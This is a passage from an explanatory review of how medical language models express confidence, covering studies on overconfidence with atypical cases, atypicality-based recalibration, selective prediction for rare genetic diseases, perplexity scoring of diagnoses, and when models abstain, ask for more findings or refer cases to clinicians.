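A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help decide which answers to check. Good calibration can also hide shortcut errors. For example, a model might assign 95% confidence to its answers in 100 heart attack cases, getting the 95 typical cases right and missing the five without chest pain. Its calibration is perfect overall, but it is also 95% confident in the five wrong answers, where a warning matters.

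### Confidence on M-ARC

Kim and colleagues tested models on M-ARC, their set of questions meant to provoke the Einstellung effect. They asked each question 15 times, varying the patient's age by up to 10 days, and measured a model's confidence by how often its answers agreed. The age changes make no medical difference because none of the patients is a newborn or an infant. Even the four most accurate models were overconfident, and smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were more overconfident. The models were much more accurate and much better calibrated on 254 ordinary questions about clinical knowledge.

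The method probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. Where they could, Kim and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. At zero, a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, so one that favours an option by only 55% to 45% could repeat it 15 times and look certain. The result still matters in practice, because a user who checks an answer by asking again may get the same false reassurance.

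### Rating how atypical a case is

In 2024, Qin and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence by having models rate how unusual a case was. Their method, Atypical Presentations Recalibration, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence, C.
2. In the same response, it rates how typical the case is, from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical). One version of the prompt asks for a single rating of the whole scenario, and another asks for a rating of each symptom and sign.
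3. A formula combines the K ratings, A₁ to A_K, with the stated confidence:

adjusted confidence = C × (1/K) × Σ e^(Aₖ − 1)

Suppose a model is 90% confident and rates three findings 1, 1 and 0.2. Its adjusted confidence is 73%. If it instead gave the whole scenario a single rating of 0.2, its adjusted confidence would be 40%.

Qin and colleagues tested four models on MedQA, on 2,816 questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and on 500 yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA). They report that the method reduced calibration errors by about 60%. The scenario version usually worked best. These are its results on MedQA, with those of a plain request for confidence before each arrow:

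| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.351 → 0.084 | 0.363 → 0.262 | 0.553 → 0.530 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.331 → 0.124 | 0.336 → 0.259 | 0.613 → 0.547 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.369 → 0.105 | 0.385 → 0.268 | 0.530 → 0.510 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.133 → 0.085 | 0.190 → 0.181 | 0.670 → 0.693 |

The gains in calibration are large, but they don't show that the models recognised their likely errors. The formula can only lower confidence, and lowering the confidence of an overconfident model almost always improves calibration. Three of the four Brier scores are still worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving 50% confidence. Across all three datasets, the scenario version lowered the AUC in 9 of 12 comparisons. Rating each finding was more encouraging, raising the AUC in 8 of 12, but two of the largest rises came with steep falls in Gemini's accuracy.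 For GPT-4-turbo on MedQA, reasoning step by step gave a better calibration error (0.065) and Brier score (0.132) than either version.

A model that misses an atypical presentation is also unlikely to rate it correctly, because whether a finding seems typical depends on the diagnosis being considered. If a model attributes the breathlessness of the woman with a painless heart attack to a lung problem, it will rate that symptom as typical and its confidence will stay high. The model is also prompted to rate symptoms and signs, so it may never rate the absence of chest pain. Qin and colleagues found no consistent relation between GPT-3.5-turbo's ratings and either its accuracy or its calibration error. A direct test would compare a model's ratings with physicians' grades of the same cases, such as the grades Shikino and colleagues assigned to their 25 vignettes.

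### Choosing which rare-disease cases to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and leaves the other cases for review. Jiang, Fu and colleagues tested this in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) on a sample of 2,000 published patient records. The systems ranked possible genetic diseases based on the findings listed in each record. The researchers called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 10 people per million, and less rare otherwise.

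| System | First choice right, less rare | First choice right, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser (not a language model) | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| The researchers' own matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

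(With reasoning on, DeepSeek returned no answer for some of the harder cases. On the ultra-rare cases that it answered in both modes, reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points.)

Low accuracy limits what even perfect confidence could achieve. If a system is right in a fraction p of all cases and answers a fraction c of them, its accuracy on the answered cases can be at most

min(1, p / c)

Qwen2.5-VL-32B would put the right disease first for about 43 of 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Even if it answered only 100 of those cases and included all 43, it would be wrong more often than right. The model was good at ranking its answers to these cases by how likely they were to be right (an AUC of 0.905), but its stated confidence was far too high. Its calibration error rose from 0.42 for less rare diseases to 0.73 for ultra-rare ones. The stronger DeepSeek models are not limited in this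 way. On the 10% of ultra-rare cases in which they were most confident, their accuracy was close to that of the matching program on its own most confident 10%.

Systems that score every disease on a list commonly give an answer when the top score is high. Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the top two scores can be a better guide to whether the answer is right. A patient with many recorded findings may get high scores for many diseases at once, so a top score of 90 means little if the second is 89. Subtracting the second score from the first removes whatever raised both. Exomiser, a program that clinicians use to rank genes that could explain a patient's findings, was right in 29.0% of the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the largest gaps, compared with 13.3% of all ultra-rare cases. The top score could not be used to select a tenth of the cases in the same way, because too many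 tied for the highest value.

For the matching program, the figures were 81.0% using the gap and 45.8% using the top score. These are probably too high, because the patient records and the program's disease profiles came partly from the same publications. Under the strictest correction for this overlap, accuracy was only 12.3% among the cases selected by the gap. The gap also doesn't show whether the right disease is on the list. None of the 217 sampled patients with only one or two recorded findings qualified as a confident case, so the method is of little use for patients on their first visit.

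A shortcut association could also produce a large gap by raising the score of a single disease. The method needs a fixed list of diseases with comparable scores, which a chatbot's free-text answer doesn't provide.

The drop in accuracy for ultra-rare diseases may occur because people write less about them, rather than because of rarity itself. A few famous diseases dominate the less rare group, and neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for about a third of its cases. When every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases falls from about 40% to about 10%.

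Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing diseases with similar numbers of cases in their collection, using case counts as a stand-in for how much people write about each disease. The gap in accuracy barely changed. But case counts only roughly track how often a disease appears in training text, and one of the two comparisons had just 13 pairs of diseases. They also cite a study that found no drop in accuracy for rarer diseases and attributed the differences between diseases to how often medical papers mention them. Counting mentions in an open model's training text would be a better test.

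### How predictable is the diagnosis?

Another approach uses a separate model to check how well a case description supports a diagnosis. In September 2026, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the text of a case followed by "The final diagnosis is". They then measured how predictable each proposed diagnosis was as the next words. For a diagnosis d with N tokens, x₁ to x_N, and a case description c, the score is

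perplexity(d given c) = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ given c and the earlier tokens of d) ]

A perplexity of 40 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 40 equally likely ones. Lower scores are supposed to indicate better support.

The diagnoses came from lists of ten that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 produced in 2023 for 392 published case reports. Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3 and wrong ones 133.3, and perplexity distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.666. But the correct diagnosis had the lowest perplexity in its list only about a quarter of the time. That is better than the roughly one in ten expected by chance but much worse than GPT-4's own ranking, which put the correct diagnosis first in 214 (63%) of the 340 GPT-4 lists that contained it.

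The score also depends on the same next-word prediction that produces shortcuts. Familiar words are easier to predict, and "heart attack" is probably less predictable after a description without chest pain. The score could therefore penalise a correct diagnosis because the case is atypical. Hirosawa and colleagues adjusted for the length of each diagnosis and, roughly, for how common its words were, and the score was still linked to correctness. They did not score the diagnoses against other patients' descriptions, which would show how much of the score depends on the particular case.

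### Asking, abstaining and referring

Kim and colleagues suggest that models could leave unusual cases to doctors, but a model would have to recognise that a case is unusual or that information is missing. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise missing information by removing key details from exam questions. They measured a model's uncertainty by how many answer options its shortlist needed to include the right one 90% of the time. Removing the details increased uncertainty much less than adding an "abstain" option did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little.

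Part of the new option's effect may arise simply because the model has one more choice to put on the shortlist. The weak response to missing details is more informative, because a model that answers from a strong association can still do so after the decisive finding is removed, as long as the familiar clue remains.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 computer-generated cases from DDXPlus, showing each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its information. The models could give a diagnosis or decline to, either by asking for one more finding or by referring the case to a clinician. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the information available, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen 3.8 asked for more in half of them, although there was nothing left to reveal.

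When Qwen asked for a finding and got it, it made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% when it got a random finding. Its diagnoses were no more accurate with the requested finding (64.8%) than with a random one (66.7%). The difference in how often it diagnosed was borderline, but the result suggests that more information can increase confidence without improving judgment. Qwen also answered the same cases with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. With three choices, it avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses it had made with two, but missed 43 of the 105 correct ones. Nobody had determined which cases a doctor should see, so the study can't show whether the referrals were appropriate.

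Wang and colleagues tested a more active check for questions on which all eight answers agreed. Their system, ProbeGuard, searches medical texts for evidence supporting other options and has the model answer again with that evidence. With Qwen3-8B, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it was wrong, depending on the test, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it was right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it new evidence changed none of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers. General advice to doubt the first diagnosis may do little on its own, at least for small models.

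Most of the wrong answers survived even the search for counter-evidence. ProbeGuard combines this check with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another, and sets a threshold meant to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. It answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% if it had answered them all. But the limit in that test was 15%, so answering every question would also have met it. With more data for setting the threshold, ProbeGuard could guarantee a limit of 10%, but only by declining 78% of the questions. The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble those used to set the threshold, so a clinic with more atypical patients could see more errors.

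Declining to answer also has risks. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its output than when they had no system, apparently because they took the missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong. A system that refers the woman without chest pain to a doctor should therefore state that it has not ruled out a heart attack.
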